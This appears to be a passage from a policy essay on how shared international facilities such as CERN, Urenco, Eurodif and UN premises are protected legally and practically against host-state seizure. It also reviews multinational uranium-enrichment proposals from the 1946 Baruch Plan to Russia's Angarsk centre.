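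Switzerland also gave up the option of quietly putting pressure on CERN by keeping people out of the country. It must help member states' delegates to enter regardless of its relations with their governments, and it may not apply its immigration restrictions to CERN's staff or invited guests, whatever their nationality.

CERN's *Protocol on the privileges and immunities* (2004) offers similar protection in every member state that joins it, which is useful because CERN's people and equipment travel. The protocol expressly rules out seizure by legislation, so a parliament that nationalised CERN's property would breach it. Some countries have to write such promises into their own law before their courts will apply them. In Scotland, *The International Organisations (Immunities and Privileges) (Scotland) Order 2009* gives CERN's premises the same inviolability as an embassy's.

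The law on embassies also requires the host to protect the premises against intruders and damage. CERN's agreement with Switzerland has no separate article on this duty, but French or Swiss police may enter the site to keep order if the Director-General asks.

### Consent and disputes

Swiss and French law still apply on CERN's site despite its immunity, and CERN has to cooperate with the authorities in enforcing them. Under the 2004 protocol it may not shelter anyone the police are looking for, and in a fire the emergency services may assume that the Director-General consents to their entry. The Director-General must lift an employee's immunity if the immunity would obstruct justice and CERN can do without it. Only the Council can waive CERN's own immunity under the protocol.

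If suppliers had no legal way to recover unpaid bills from CERN, they would be reluctant to work with it. CERN must therefore put an arbitration clause in its contracts, and its immunity does not prevent a supplier from enforcing the award.

Disputes between CERN and Switzerland go to a three-member tribunal. Each side appoints one member, and those two choose the chair. If they cannot agree, the President of the International Court of Justice chooses. The 1955 agreement doesn't say what happens if the host refuses to appoint its member. Under the protocol, the other side can ask the President to fill the seat after two months. The award is final, but the tribunal cannot make a government obey it.

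### The host's lawful ways round

The 1955 agreement does not limit Switzerland's right to take precautions for its own security. The Swiss government may act before contacting CERN, but it must contact CERN as quickly as circumstances permit so that the two can agree on how to protect CERN's interests. France has a similar exception, according to Taittinger, and the 2004 protocol gives one to every state that joins.

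None of these texts defines security. CERN could argue before the tribunal that occupying a laboratory is not a precaution, but Swiss police would already be in the building by then. Switzerland could not block the hearing by citing security, whereas a member of Urenco can.

Switzerland could also end the agreement, since either side may ask to revise it and, if the talks fail, cancel it on two years' notice. The 2004 protocol would still bind a host that had joined it. CERN's Council can move the organisation's seat by a two-thirds vote of all members, but only to a place where CERN has another laboratory, and the tunnel would stay where it is. If the members dissolved CERN, the state with the seat would normally wind it up and distribute any surplus among them in proportion to what each had paid.

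CERN's protections also have smaller gaps. Its Swiss employees remain liable for military service unless they are on a short agreed list. In a general mobilisation, CERN can only ask the army to defer the others, so Switzerland could call up part of the staff without entering a building. In France, inviolability under the 1972 agreement covers buildings, fenced land and underground works, but not the open fields above the tunnel.

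### A machine that crosses a border

The Swiss Federal Council's *Convention entre le Conseil fédéral de la Confédération suisse et le Gouvernement* (1965) sets out how France and Switzerland deal with each other at the site. Each country's law applies on its own side, and its officials may normally act only there. In an emergency, police investigating a crime on one side can cross to the other, arrest a suspect and seize evidence, but they must hand both over to the other country's officers. The usual extradition rules then apply. The police may use their weapons only in self-defence.

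Having two legal systems on one site complicated even routine work at CERN. The French Assemblée nationale records that companies providing services on both sides of the border had to follow French and Swiss law at once, and that CERN asked for a remedy. Since 2014, the two countries have applied to each new contract the employment rules of the country where most of the work is likely to take place.

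The border gives some protection against seizure. The ring works only as a whole, so a government that took over its own side would need its neighbour to run it. Either host could still stop the machine. The 1965 convention lets each country's civil and military authorities take whatever measures they consider necessary for national security, without having to consult the other host. Dividing a site across a border therefore does much more to deter a host that wants to use the facility than one that wants to shut it down.

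### Is there anything at CERN worth seizing?

CERN's Convention bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available, so a host state would gain almost nothing by taking information it will receive anyway. The equipment is valuable, but the accelerators need a great deal of electricity and specialist staff, and institutes in many countries built and maintain the detectors. A host that seized the site would probably lose most of the scientists who make the equipment useful.

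Rolf Heuer, a former Director-General of CERN, said that its commitments to pure research and publication had made it more attractive and ensured peaceful collaboration between scientists from all countries. His explanation fits the legal record, though the head of the laboratory could be expected to say this. Switzerland has had a broad security exception since 1955 and could have tried to use it, but has had no reason to.

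CERN has always had both immunity and little to hide, so we can't separate the effects of the two by looking at its history. No one has tried to seize it, and the lack of anything to gain seems a better explanation for this than immunity. Immunity probably matters more in ordinary years, when it keeps tax offices, creditors and local courts from interfering with the work. An enrichment plant could not copy CERN's rule of publishing its results, because its centrifuge designs are secret.

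### Urenco has no such immunity

Urenco is a company, and the Treaty of Almelo does not make its plants inviolable. Police with a warrant can search them, courts can enforce debts against them, and a parliament can nationalise them if it pays compensation. The IAEA, as an international organisation, obtained immunities for its fuel reserve in Kazakhstan, but Urenco's partners would have only the treaty to rely on, and its arbitration clause is weak.

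A government can also take control of a company without occupying its facilities. On 30 September 2025 the Netherlands, one of Urenco's hosts, issued an order under a 1952 law on essential goods that gave it power over decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. The Dutch minister feared that the owner would move technology and production out of Europe. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which finish most of its chips, and carmakers in several countries ran short. The minister suspended the order on 19 November.

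The Chinese owner had no immunity, but its government controlled something the Dutch needed. Urenco's members have similar protection, because a government that seized the plant on its own territory would risk its stake in the other plants and its supply of new centrifuges.

### UNRWA in East Jerusalem

UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, had its headquarters in the Sheikh Jarrah district of East Jerusalem. Israel captured East Jerusalem from Jordan in 1967 and considers it part of its territory, while most other governments consider it occupied. Israel joined the UN's 1946 Convention on Privileges and Immunities in 1949, according to News Ghana's *Israel Demolishes UNRWA Headquarters in East Jerusalem After Legislative Ban*. Like CERN's agreements, the Convention makes premises inviolable, in this case the UN's, and protects property from search, confiscation and expropriation.

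In October 2024 Israel's parliament banned UNRWA from operating in Israeli territory and forbade officials to deal with it. Israel accused UNRWA of aiding Hamas and some UNRWA employees of taking part in the attack of 7 October 2023. UNRWA denied helping Hamas and said it had dismissed nine people after finding evidence of their involvement in the attack. In November 2024 Israel cancelled a 1967 agreement that had governed its cooperation with the agency, though the 1946 Convention remained in force.

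On 22 October 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on Israel's obligations towards the UN. Secretary-General António Guterres said the court had confirmed that states may not take executive, administrative, judicial or legislative action against UN property. Israeli authorities entered UNRWA's compound on 8 December. New laws that month cut off water and electricity to the agency's buildings and allowed the state to reclaim the land.

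On 20 January 2026, police removed the private guards and bulldozers began to demolish the buildings. The UN's team in the Palestinian territory called this a grave violation of the Convention (United Nations, 2026).

Israel's foreign ministry argued that UNRWA's compound had lost its immunity because the state owned the land and UNRWA had already stopped working there. It did not claim a right to demolish inviolable premises. UNRWA's head, Philippe Lazzarini, replied that the agency had leased the land from Jordan since 1952 and that ownership had never been transferred, as Israel National News' *UNRWA rejects Israeli claim to eastern Jerusalem HQ* reports.

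The second part of the Israeli argument is more worrying for other organisations, because if immunity ends when the work ends, a host can outlaw the work and then treat the empty building as ordinary property. The UN maintains that the compound stayed UN premises throughout.

On 17 May 2026 the Israeli government approved an army museum, a recruitment office and an office for the defence minister on the site. The area set aside for the museum and recruitment office is 36 dunams, or 3.6 hectares (Turan 2026, *UN calls on Israel to honor inviolability of UNRWA sites*). The UN's lawyers warned Israel again that the dispute could go to the International Court of Justice. Danny Danon, Israel's ambassador to the UN, answered that legal threats would not deter Israel (Ynet, *UN threatens Hague action over Israeli plan to build*).

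Israeli forces took a second site, the Kalandia Training Centre, on 25 August. This time the premises were in use, with staff preparing for the new school year. Prime Minister Netanyahu said the reason was UNRWA employees' involvement in terrorism, according to i24NEWS's *UN condemns 'unlawful seizure' of UNRWA facility in East Jerusalem* (2026). Israel again disputed the agency's rights to the land, saying the Jewish National Fund had owned it since 1937. The city began converting the site into a school and community complex.

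Guterres wrote to Netanyahu that the seizure of UNRWA's Jerusalem facility was the fifth unauthorised entry there since May, and that the UN had not waived its immunity. *UN threatens to sue Israel over seizure of UNRWA facility in Jerusalem* (Rosenberg, 2026) describes the letter as a threat to sue. The UN cannot sue Israel at the International Court of Justice, because only states can be parties to cases there. Under Section 30 of the 1946 Convention, it can instead ask the court for an advisory opinion, which both sides must accept as decisive. The Secretary-General can't make the request alone, so the General Assembly would probably have to vote for it.

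Israel's High Court is due to hear a challenge to the laws against UNRWA. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court to hear challenge to laws restricting UNRWA operations* reports that ten Palestinian residents and two rights groups brought the case. UNRWA is not a petitioner, perhaps because asking the host's courts for help may look like accepting their authority over it.

By early September the legal response had not recovered either site. In November a UN committee of all member states reaffirmed UNRWA's mandate, but that does not in itself return the sites. Germany, Italy and several other EU countries abstained, according to Israel National News' *UN Watch*, which relays the views of an advocacy group critical of the agency.

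UNRWA is an extreme case because few host states accuse an organization they host of terrorism or contest the status of the land its premises stand on. Its treatment is therefore not evidence that Switzerland might do the same to CERN. But members of a consortium need inviolability most when relations with the host have broken down, and UNRWA's inviolability neither prevented the seizures nor reversed them.

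### UN offices in Yemen

The Houthis have controlled Sanaa, Yemen's capital, since 2014, but most governments do not recognise them as Yemen's government. In August 2024 they forced local employees of the UN's human rights office in Sanaa to hand over the office's keys, documents, furniture and vehicles. They raided other UN agencies in August 2025, after an Israeli air strike killed their prime minister. In October they entered a UN residential compound and held twenty staff inside. On 29 January 2026 they entered at least six empty UN offices and removed telecommunications equipment and vehicles.

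They have also detained UN employees, accusing some of them of spying. The UN counted 73 in detention in January 2026, all Yemenis. Foreign staff can usually leave a country that turns against their employer, but local staff and their families have to stay. An organisation's immunity for official acts does little to protect an employee whose captors do not recognise it.

The Security Council and the Secretary-General demanded the release of the detainees and the return of the property. Legal remedies were even weaker than in Jerusalem, because the 1946 Convention binds Yemen, whose recognised government, based in Aden, had not seized anything. A ruling against Yemen would not have given that government control of Sanaa. The UN moved its coordinator to Aden in September 2025, and the World Food Programme decided to close its operations in the north. The UN's main means of pressure was withdrawing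 aid, and much of the harm fell on the people who depended on that aid.

A headquarters agreement assumes that the government that signed it will keep control of the site. Members of a shared facility therefore have to consider who might govern the site in twenty years as well as who governs it now.

### Data embassies

A data embassy is a set of servers in one country that holds another government's data, with protection similar to an embassy's. Estonia and Luxembourg signed the first agreement for one on 20 June 2017. Estonia keeps most of its public records only in electronic form and feared losing them in a cyberattack or an occupation. It now stores copies of its most important registers, including those for population, land and companies, in a data centre run by Luxembourg's government.

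Estonia and Luxembourg needed a special agreement because the ordinary law on embassies covers diplomatic missions, not rented server rooms. Their agreement makes the premises inviolable and exempts them from search, requisition, attachment and execution. Attachment and execution are ways a court can seize property for a debt. Luxembourg still provides the building, power and cooling, so Estonia depends on it to keep supplying them as well as to respect the agreement's protections.

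Keeping copies of Estonia's data in Luxembourg carries little risk in peacetime, since Estonia has the originals at home and both countries belong to the EU and NATO. If Estonia were occupied, the copies in Luxembourg might be the only ones beyond the occupier's reach, and the occupier might install a government that claimed the right to collect them. Luxembourg would then have to decide which government's consent counted. Inviolability would protect the Estonian state only if Luxembourg continued to recognise its rightful government.

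Saudi Arabia has proposed a broader and commercial version. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation, with three kinds of site:

- A private hub would be for a foreign government's own use, under that country's law and an agreement between the two states.
- An extended hub would belong to an operator serving other customers, again under the foreign country's law and with an agreement between the states.
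- In a virtual hub, a Saudi provider would store customers' data under the law of an approved foreign country, whose courts could issue orders about the data.

The consultation closed in May 2025, and Saudi Arabia does not appear to have enacted the law since. If it does, the protection will depend mainly on the agreements made under it. Saudi Arabia could repeal the statute on its own, whereas a treaty would at least give the other state a legal claim if Saudi Arabia broke it. Choosing a foreign law for the data also doesn't bar Saudi officials from entering the building. A customer in a virtual hub might win an order from a foreign court and still need Saudi officials to enforce it.

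### An attack from outside

Inviolability binds the host, but other states can also destroy a facility. On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began a bombing campaign against Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage, power failures, and water damage from fighting the fires.

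Amazon divides its data centres in the Emirates into three zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. The strikes disabled much of two zones. The company advised customers to restore their systems from backups and move them to other parts of the world.

Neither host had broken a promise to Amazon, and both were under attack themselves. An international organisation's immunity would not have helped, because a host with a duty to protect premises must take reasonable steps but need not intercept every drone. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilian property, but a building can lose that protection if it makes an effective contribution to military action. An attacker can claim this about a data centre with both military and civilian customers, and outsiders cannot easily check whose work was running there.

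Customers who already had copies of their data abroad could start again wherever they found spare computers. Keeping a copy of most data in another country is cheap, but a second set of machines costs about as much as the first.

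## What did Iran's share in Eurodif secure?

Iran's share in Eurodif, the French-based enrichment company, secured the repayment of a loan and a right to dividends, but no uranium. In the 1970s Iran lent France $1 billion, acquired an indirect 10% stake in the company and paid $180 million in advance for enrichment. After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled the orders. When Iran asked for uranium in 1991, France refused.

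### How Iran bought in

France, Italy, Belgium, Spain and Sweden founded Eurodif in 1973 to build a gaseous diffusion plant at Tricastin, in southern France. Such a plant enriches uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers, which lighter molecules pass through slightly more easily. Sweden withdrew in 1974, and its 10% stake later went to Iran.

The oil-producing states had quadrupled the price of oil by January 1974, which left France short of foreign currency and Iran rich in it. Auffant's *Oil for Atoms* (2022), a history based on French and American archives, traces their nuclear deal to a meeting in Zurich that February. The shah suggested to Jean Blancard, the French government's energy delegate, that the two countries exchange Iranian oil for French nuclear power. France and Iran signed a nuclear agreement on 27 June.

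Before the signing, Iran's prime minister, Amir-Abbas Hoveyda, had asked for a stake in Eurodif. He half-joked that Iran could afford 22.5 per cent and would buy it from Italy if France made no offer. Blancard saw the stake as a useful bargaining chip but wanted to limit it to 3.5 per cent, and he worried that Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states would ask next. Iran's reasons for wanting enrichment were also in question. In June a French magazine quoted the shah saying that Iran would have nuclear weapons "certainly, and sooner than is believed". Iranian state agencies denied that he had said it.

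By October a West German company was negotiating to sell Iran two large reactors, and Eurodif was in serious financial difficulty. Blancard now favoured letting Iran in. According to Auffant, Iran made the $1 billion loan in exchange for the right to acquire 10 per cent of Eurodif.

### What the agreements promised

France's highest civil court summarised the terms in *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* (Court of Cassation, 1989). Under agreements of 23 February 1975, Iran agreed to lend money to the French Atomic Energy Commission, a state body, and the French state guaranteed repayment. Another agreement gave Iran's atomic energy organisation control of 10 per cent of Eurodif's capital and a right to the same proportion of its enriched uranium.

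Iran held its stake through Sofidif, a company owned jointly by the French and Iranian atomic energy authorities. According to a study prepared for the US government and quoted in Barzashka's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, Sofidif held 25 per cent of Eurodif in 1977, France held 28 per cent directly, Italy held 25 per cent, and Belgium and Spain held 11 per cent each. Iran owned 40 per cent of Sofidif, which gave it an indirect stake of 10 per cent in Eurodif.

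France owned the other 60 per cent of Sofidif. If that majority decided how Sofidif voted, France controlled 53 per cent of Eurodif's shares, compared with the 28 per cent it held directly. Iran's investment may therefore have strengthened French control of the company.

Iran's share entitled it to buy a tenth of the plant's output. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* puts that output at 8 million SWU a year, so Iran could have bought 800,000. A large power reactor needs very roughly 120,000 SWU a year, so Iran's share could have supplied six or seven. By the end of 1974, Iran had arranged to buy four reactors, but the shah hoped eventually to have more than 20,000 megawatts of nuclear power, or about twenty large reactors.

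In 1977 Iran paid a further $180 million for future enrichment. It also directly owned 20 per cent of Coredif, a company the partners formed in 1975 to study a second plant, which they never built.

### Cancellation and the frozen loan

The plant began operating in 1979, the year of Iran's revolution. Iran had already stopped telling Eurodif how much enrichment it needed and had suspended its payments as a shareholder and as a customer. According to Arms Control Today, Ayatollah Khomeini was not interested in nuclear power at first. In June the new government gave notice that it was abandoning the nuclear programme and would stop acquiring enriched uranium, so Eurodif lost the buyer of a tenth of its output just as production began.

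Eurodif and Sofidif began arbitration to claim compensation. They also asked the commercial court in Paris for a conservatory attachment, which freezes an asset so it is still there if the claimant wins. The court's president froze money that the Atomic Energy Commission and the French state owed Iran for the loan, up to a provisional limit of nine billion francs.

The Atomic Energy Commission was on both sides of this dispute. It owed Iran the money, and it owned most of Sofidif, which had asked the court to stop the money from leaving France.

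Iran argued that the funds belonged to a foreign state, so they were immune from seizure. The Paris appeal court agreed in 1982, because the money would become ordinary public funds once Iran had it back. The Court of Cassation overturned that ruling in 1984. It held that a state loses this immunity if it has committed the assets to a commercial activity and the claim arises from that activity. The Versailles appeal court applied this test in July 1986 and kept the funds frozen. The Court of Cassation rejected Iran's final appeal on 20 March 1989.

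The ruling matters to any state that finances a plant abroad. Iran had lent the money under an agreement between governments, with a state guarantee, and the loan contract did not expressly tie the funds to commercial use. The judges nevertheless found a commercial purpose in the surrounding agreements. Framatome, the French company that had contracted to build two of Iran's reactors, pursued the same money after an arbitral award of July 1985. Its case reached the Court of Cassation in *Ministry for Economic and Financial Affairs (Iran) v Société Framatome* (1990).

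The French government repaid part of the loan while the courts were still hearing these cases. In late 1986 it agreed to pay $330 million and to send the loan dispute to international arbitration. Iran's parliament ratified the agreement on 17 May 1987, according to the energy newsletter MEES's *Majlis Approves Arbitration for Eurodif Dispute* (1987). That December a French spokesman hinted at a second instalment, shortly after the two countries had apparently agreed to return each other's embassy staff (MEES's *France Hints at Second Repayment of Eurodif Loan* (1987)). By then, repayment seems to have depended at least as much on diplomacy as on the courts.

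### The request for uranium and the settlement

In July 1991 Iran's foreign minister, Ali Akbar Velayati, went to Paris to complete a settlement. The Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt* cites reports in two French newspapers that he asked at the last moment for enriched uranium and that France refused. The French foreign ministry said only that "a grain of sand" remained in the way. At the time, Iran had no working nuclear power station, and France had just announced that it would sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

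The two governments settled at the end of the year. Iran received a total of $1.6 billion for the loan and interest, according to Arms Control Today, and French firms received compensation for their losses, partly through an export insurer. Iran kept its stake in Sofidif, but the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) confirmed that the 1991 agreements gave Iran no access to Eurodif's technology and no right to take enriched uranium.

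### Who broke the bargain?

In the French account, Iran was at fault because it stopped paying partway through its contracts and declared that it no longer wanted the enriched uranium. France says the supply contract expired in 1990, before Iran changed its mind. Iran complains that France refused to deliver to a partner that had helped pay for the plant and still owned part of it.

The French account is convincing for 1979. Eurodif could hardly have denied Iran uranium when Iran had just cancelled its order, and the company had a real claim for compensation.

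The 1991 refusal is harder to judge because it depends on where Iran's right to uranium came from. The 1975 agreement linked a tenth of the output to a tenth of the capital, so Iran could argue that the right lasted as long as it kept its shares. If the right came only from a supply contract with an end date, France owed nothing after 1990. However, this defence implies that the contract remained in force until then despite Iran's cancellation.

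The courts ruled on the frozen money and did not examine who was right about the contracts. The reasons French newspapers gave for the refusal had little to do with an expiry date. A government that thinks a customer has no civilian use for uranium, or that a delivery would be politically embarrassing, has the same reasons to refuse while a contract is still valid.

French suspicion later proved to have some basis. Iran acknowledged to the IAEA in 2003 that it had decided in 1985 to start a centrifuge programme and had received drawings through a foreign intermediary around 1987. It had kept this work secret while negotiating with France.

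### What the share was worth

Iran got its loan back, but late. By 1991, American consumer prices were about two and a half times their 1975 level, so $1.6 billion bought less than $1 billion had in 1975. Iran may have done somewhat better than this suggests if it received interest before the dispute or if the $1.6 billion includes the earlier instalments. The French state's guarantee was probably worth more to Iran than the shares, because it entitled Iran to a fixed sum whether or not it remained a customer.

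The stake gave Iran very little influence over the plant. Sofidif took part in Eurodif's supervisory board and passed its dividends on to its two owners. Arms Control Today points out that France's monopoly of the technology made it hard for any of the other partners to judge decisions about the plant, such as whether to invest in a new process. Eurodif supplied Belgium, Italy and Spain with fuel, but an Areva spokeswoman said in the press report *Iran owns 10 percent of French nuclear fuel plant* (2009) that Iran was a "sleeping partner" and had never received a gram of enriched uranium from France.

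Iran's share stopped yielding even dividends. In December 2006 the UN Security Council ordered states to freeze the funds of Iran's atomic energy organisation because of the country's enrichment programme. A French decree of 8 February 2007 made payments to the organisation subject to the economy minister's approval, and the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in April that the government was not approving the Sofidif dividend. A journalist asking about the 2006 dividend put it at 17 to 18 million euros, a figure the ministry neither confirmed nor denied.

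Eurodif's plant closed in 2012, after 33 years. The centrifuge plant that replaced it, Georges Besse II, uses about a fiftieth of the electricity for the same amount of enrichment, according to Energethique's *Fiche ACD 05 Enrichissement uranium*. Iran kept its stake in Sofidif after the closure. The Morning Star, a British newspaper, reports that Iran appointed a new representative to Sofidif in September 2012, and that a British minister confirmed in November 2014 that Iran and Areva still jointly owned the company. There is no public sign that Iran has sold its stake since.

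### The argument for enriching at home

Iran has cited Eurodif to argue that it cannot rely on foreign suppliers and therefore needs every stage of fuel production at home. The argument became important in the mid-2000s, when Russia proposed that Iran give up enrichment on its own territory and join a venture to enrich uranium in Russia. This would have put Iran in much the same position it had held in France, with a share in a plant on another state's territory. Arms Control Today suggested that Iran's experience with Eurodif might explain some of its reluctance.

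The argument is weakened by the fact that Iran cancelled first. Iran also decided to build centrifuges in secret about six years before France refused the uranium, so the refusal cannot have caused that decision, although the frozen loan may have contributed to it. A state that fears a cut-off has cheaper options than its own enrichment plant, such as buying from several suppliers or storing a few years' fuel. The reserve in Kazakhstan is also meant to help states facing a cut-off.

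These replies do not fully answer the Iranian objection to shared plants. Arms Control Today lists strong assurance of supply as an advantage of co-owning a plant like Eurodif, but Iran was a co-owner and got nothing when it asked. The plant operated under French law alone, so Iran had no treaty like Urenco's to invoke, and its shares gave it no practical way to make France deliver.

Some analysts worry more about what Iran might learn as a partner. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, warns against using a consortium to resolve the Iranian dispute, citing Eurodif and Khan's theft from Urenco. Eurodif's secrecy avoided that danger but left Iran dependent on French consent for every delivery. A new consortium that copied Eurodif would therefore give Iran little reason to close its own plants.

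## Why were most multinational enrichment plans never built?

Governments have discussed shared control of uranium enrichment since 1946, but most of their plans never produced a plant. Urenco and Eurodif are exceptions. The states whose programmes caused the most worry wanted to keep the option of enriching uranium on their own, and most other states could buy enriched uranium.

### The plans of 1946

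The earliest plan went much further than any later consortium. In January 1946 the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission, and the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out an American policy. Acheson relied on a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company. The result was *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

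The consultants thought that national competition over uranium was dangerous in itself. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium, the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium. States and companies could still do less dangerous work under licence. Inspection would also be simpler, because any national enrichment plant would break the rules and inspectors would not have to judge whether its purpose was peaceful.

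The Authority's plants would still have to be on some state's territory, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* admitted that United Nations guards could never hold a plant against the country around it. The report instead proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among several states, so that if one state seized those on its soil, the others could seize theirs and not fall behind. The Authority would also keep stockpiles small and store material in forms unsuitable for bombs. The report estimated that a state would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough weapons to influence a war.

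This balance would have protected the states that had plants, but not their neighbours. Even with equal plants, the Americans would have had more skill, since they had already built bombs and the Soviet Union had not. The warning time has also shrunk. A state that seized a large centrifuge plant today, along with a stock of reactor fuel material, might have enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb within weeks.

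Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as the American delegate, presented a revised version to the Commission on 14 June. In the speech, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority and the spread of plants but added punishment. Seizing one of the Authority's plants, like making a bomb, would carry a penalty fixed in advance. Baruch thought a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate. He therefore demanded that no state be able to veto punishment for breaking the agreement, as the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China each could under the United Nations Charter.

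Some delegates privately called the veto clause unrealistic, according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. They had a point, because punishing the Soviet Union could have meant fighting it under any voting rule.

The two governments also disagreed about who should give something up first. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a plan to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones. In October Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, condemned Baruch's plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly.

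Soviet delegates also objected to international ownership itself. According to the newspaper report *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, Gromyko told the Security Council in March 1947 that an authority with unlimited control would interfere without limit in a country's internal affairs. He expected a hostile majority to run the authority. In 1948 Andrei Vyshinsky added that the Authority could hold back a country's economy, and that its inspectors would give American commanders a map of Soviet military targets. He proposed national quotas of atomic material instead. India's delegate, who was not a Soviet ally, also asked why states should hand over their uranium when oil stayed in private hands. The Canadian and British delegates answered that all international cooperation requires giving up some sovereignty, and that Canada and the United States would be giving up the most.

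*The Manhattan Project*, an American government history, describes the two sides as immovable throughout the 1946 talks, but Soviet cables show one small shift. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin agreed in November to propose permanent inspection bodies, but within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. At the end of December, ten members of the Commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan then needed the Security Council's approval, and the Soviet veto there ended its chances.

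The Baruch Plan probably never had much chance. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Gromyko wrote decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the programme, and that Stalin did not expect Truman to give up American weapons either. Truman refused to part with the bomb without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build one, according to the Los Alamos National Laboratory.

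### The studies of the 1970s

Interest revived after May 1974, when India tested a nuclear device that used plutonium from a research reactor supplied by Canada. In 1975, a conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members urged them to help the IAEA study regional fuel-cycle centres, for example by providing data on costs. The agency published its study in 1977. An IAEA paper describes the study as a forum where countries could compare their future fuel needs and work out a legal and organisational form for a joint centre.

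These centres would mainly have reprocessed used fuel, which yields plutonium, but the arguments for them also applied to enrichment. One large plant should cost less per unit than several small ones, and inspectors could watch it more easily. Some states also saw membership as a way to learn enough to build their own plant later, which other states feared.

Few governments would want a plant on their soil that foreigners could switch off. *Proliferation resistance design of a plutonium cycle*, a study by American engineers, considered what would happen if the host took over a centre. It concluded that "use-denial", meaning measures that keep the host from using the plant, could gain time for other governments to respond. Such measures can be passive, such as a layout that is slow to convert, or active, such as a system that disables equipment. The study found passive measures more acceptable.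 A host's tolerance for active ones depended heavily on its concern for sovereignty and its need for the energy.

In April 1977 President Carter put off commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely and tried to discourage it elsewhere. That weakened the case for regional centres just as the IAEA's study appeared. In October forty countries met in Washington to launch the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE), according to the IAEA's *INFCE summary volume* (1980). INFCE's eight working groups covered topics from uranium supply to waste. A British minister told parliament in February 1980 that some 60 governments had adopted the reports (Hansard, 1980).

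INFCE was a technical study rather than a negotiation, so adopting its reports committed nobody to build or give up anything. American officials privately expected a mixed result. In the *INFCE Status Report* (1979), they counted as gains the findings that reusing plutonium in ordinary reactors saved little money and that used fuel could be disposed of safely without reprocessing. They listed grossly exaggerated estimates of nuclear growth among the losses.

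Nuclear power grew much less than forecast. The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation expected at least 850 gigawatts of nuclear capacity outside the communist countries by 2000, but the whole world had only about 350. Reactor orders nearly stopped in the 1980s, so enrichment suppliers competed for customers and buyers had little reason to pay for new joint plants. Governments discussed supply guarantees in an IAEA committee from 1980 to 1987 but could not agree on the conditions that would entitle a state to fuel.

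### The expert group of 2005

The discovery of Iran's secret enrichment work and of A. Q. Khan's smuggling network brought the subject back. Glaser (2009), in *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, attributes the new debate largely to fear that more countries would acquire such plants. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, suggested in 2003 that only multinational facilities should enrich or reprocess. In June 2004 he appointed experts from 26 countries, who reported after seven months. They offered five approaches, which range from small changes in the market to a new international system:

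- long-term contracts and more transparent arrangements among suppliers, with government backing;
- supply guarantees involving the IAEA, perhaps with a fuel reserve;
- voluntary conversion of national plants into multinational ones;
- new multinational plants, especially regional ones, with joint ownership, joint management or rights to the output;
- a fuel cycle organised by region or continent, if nuclear power expands greatly.

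The experts judged each approach by how well it guarded against the spread of weapons and how well it assured supply, two aims they found hard to combine. Converting an existing plant guards against the spread of weapons better than building a new one, because it need not bring the technology to states that lack it. But the plant's owner must be willing to share control.

All five approaches were voluntary. The IAEA's experts pointed out that a rule confining enrichment to multinational plants would change Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy. That right was already contentious. In February 2004 President George W. Bush had proposed that suppliers refuse enrichment equipment to any state without a working plant. To those states, this looked like an attempt to shut them out of enrichment. The Congressional Research Service (2011) was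 unsure whether developing countries would find any of the proposals attractive enough to give up what they saw as an "inalienable" right.

### The German plan and Angarsk

In 2006 Frank-Walter Steinmeier, Germany's foreign minister, proposed an enrichment plant that no single state would control. A country without enrichment would provide a site and transfer some of its sovereign rights over it to the IAEA. A group of states would finance a commercial company to run the plant with black-box centrifuges. The IAEA would decide on deliveries under criteria fixed in advance, so neither the host nor the centrifuge supplier's government could refuse fuel for political reasons. Germany did not ask any country to renounce enrichment.

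The plan addressed Iran's complaint about Eurodif. It offered less protection against seizure, because the site would still have depended on the host's roads, electricity and police. Germany worked on the details with the IAEA until about 2009 but found neither a host nor enough interested investors. By then, many governments had turned to fuel reserves, which were cheaper and required no new plant.

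Russia took an easier route by setting up a company that buys enrichment from Russian plants instead of running its own. Russia and Kazakhstan founded the company, the International Uranium Enrichment Centre, in 2007 at Angarsk in Siberia, next to an enrichment plant that had operated since the Soviet period. Armenia and Ukraine joined later. Each of the three foreign members took 10 per cent of the shares, and Russia kept 70. The shares give members enrichment services and a say in the company, but no access to centrifuge technology.

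Angarsk therefore shows that states will accept a share without technology, at least if they have no enrichment programme to give up and the share costs little. Russia owns the machines, employs the operators and decides on exports, so the plant is not jointly controlled and Russia has nothing to seize. Ukraine's share did not protect it from a hostile host. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine's nuclear company stopped buying Russian fuel and turned to the American supplier Westinghouse.

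### A consortium with Iran

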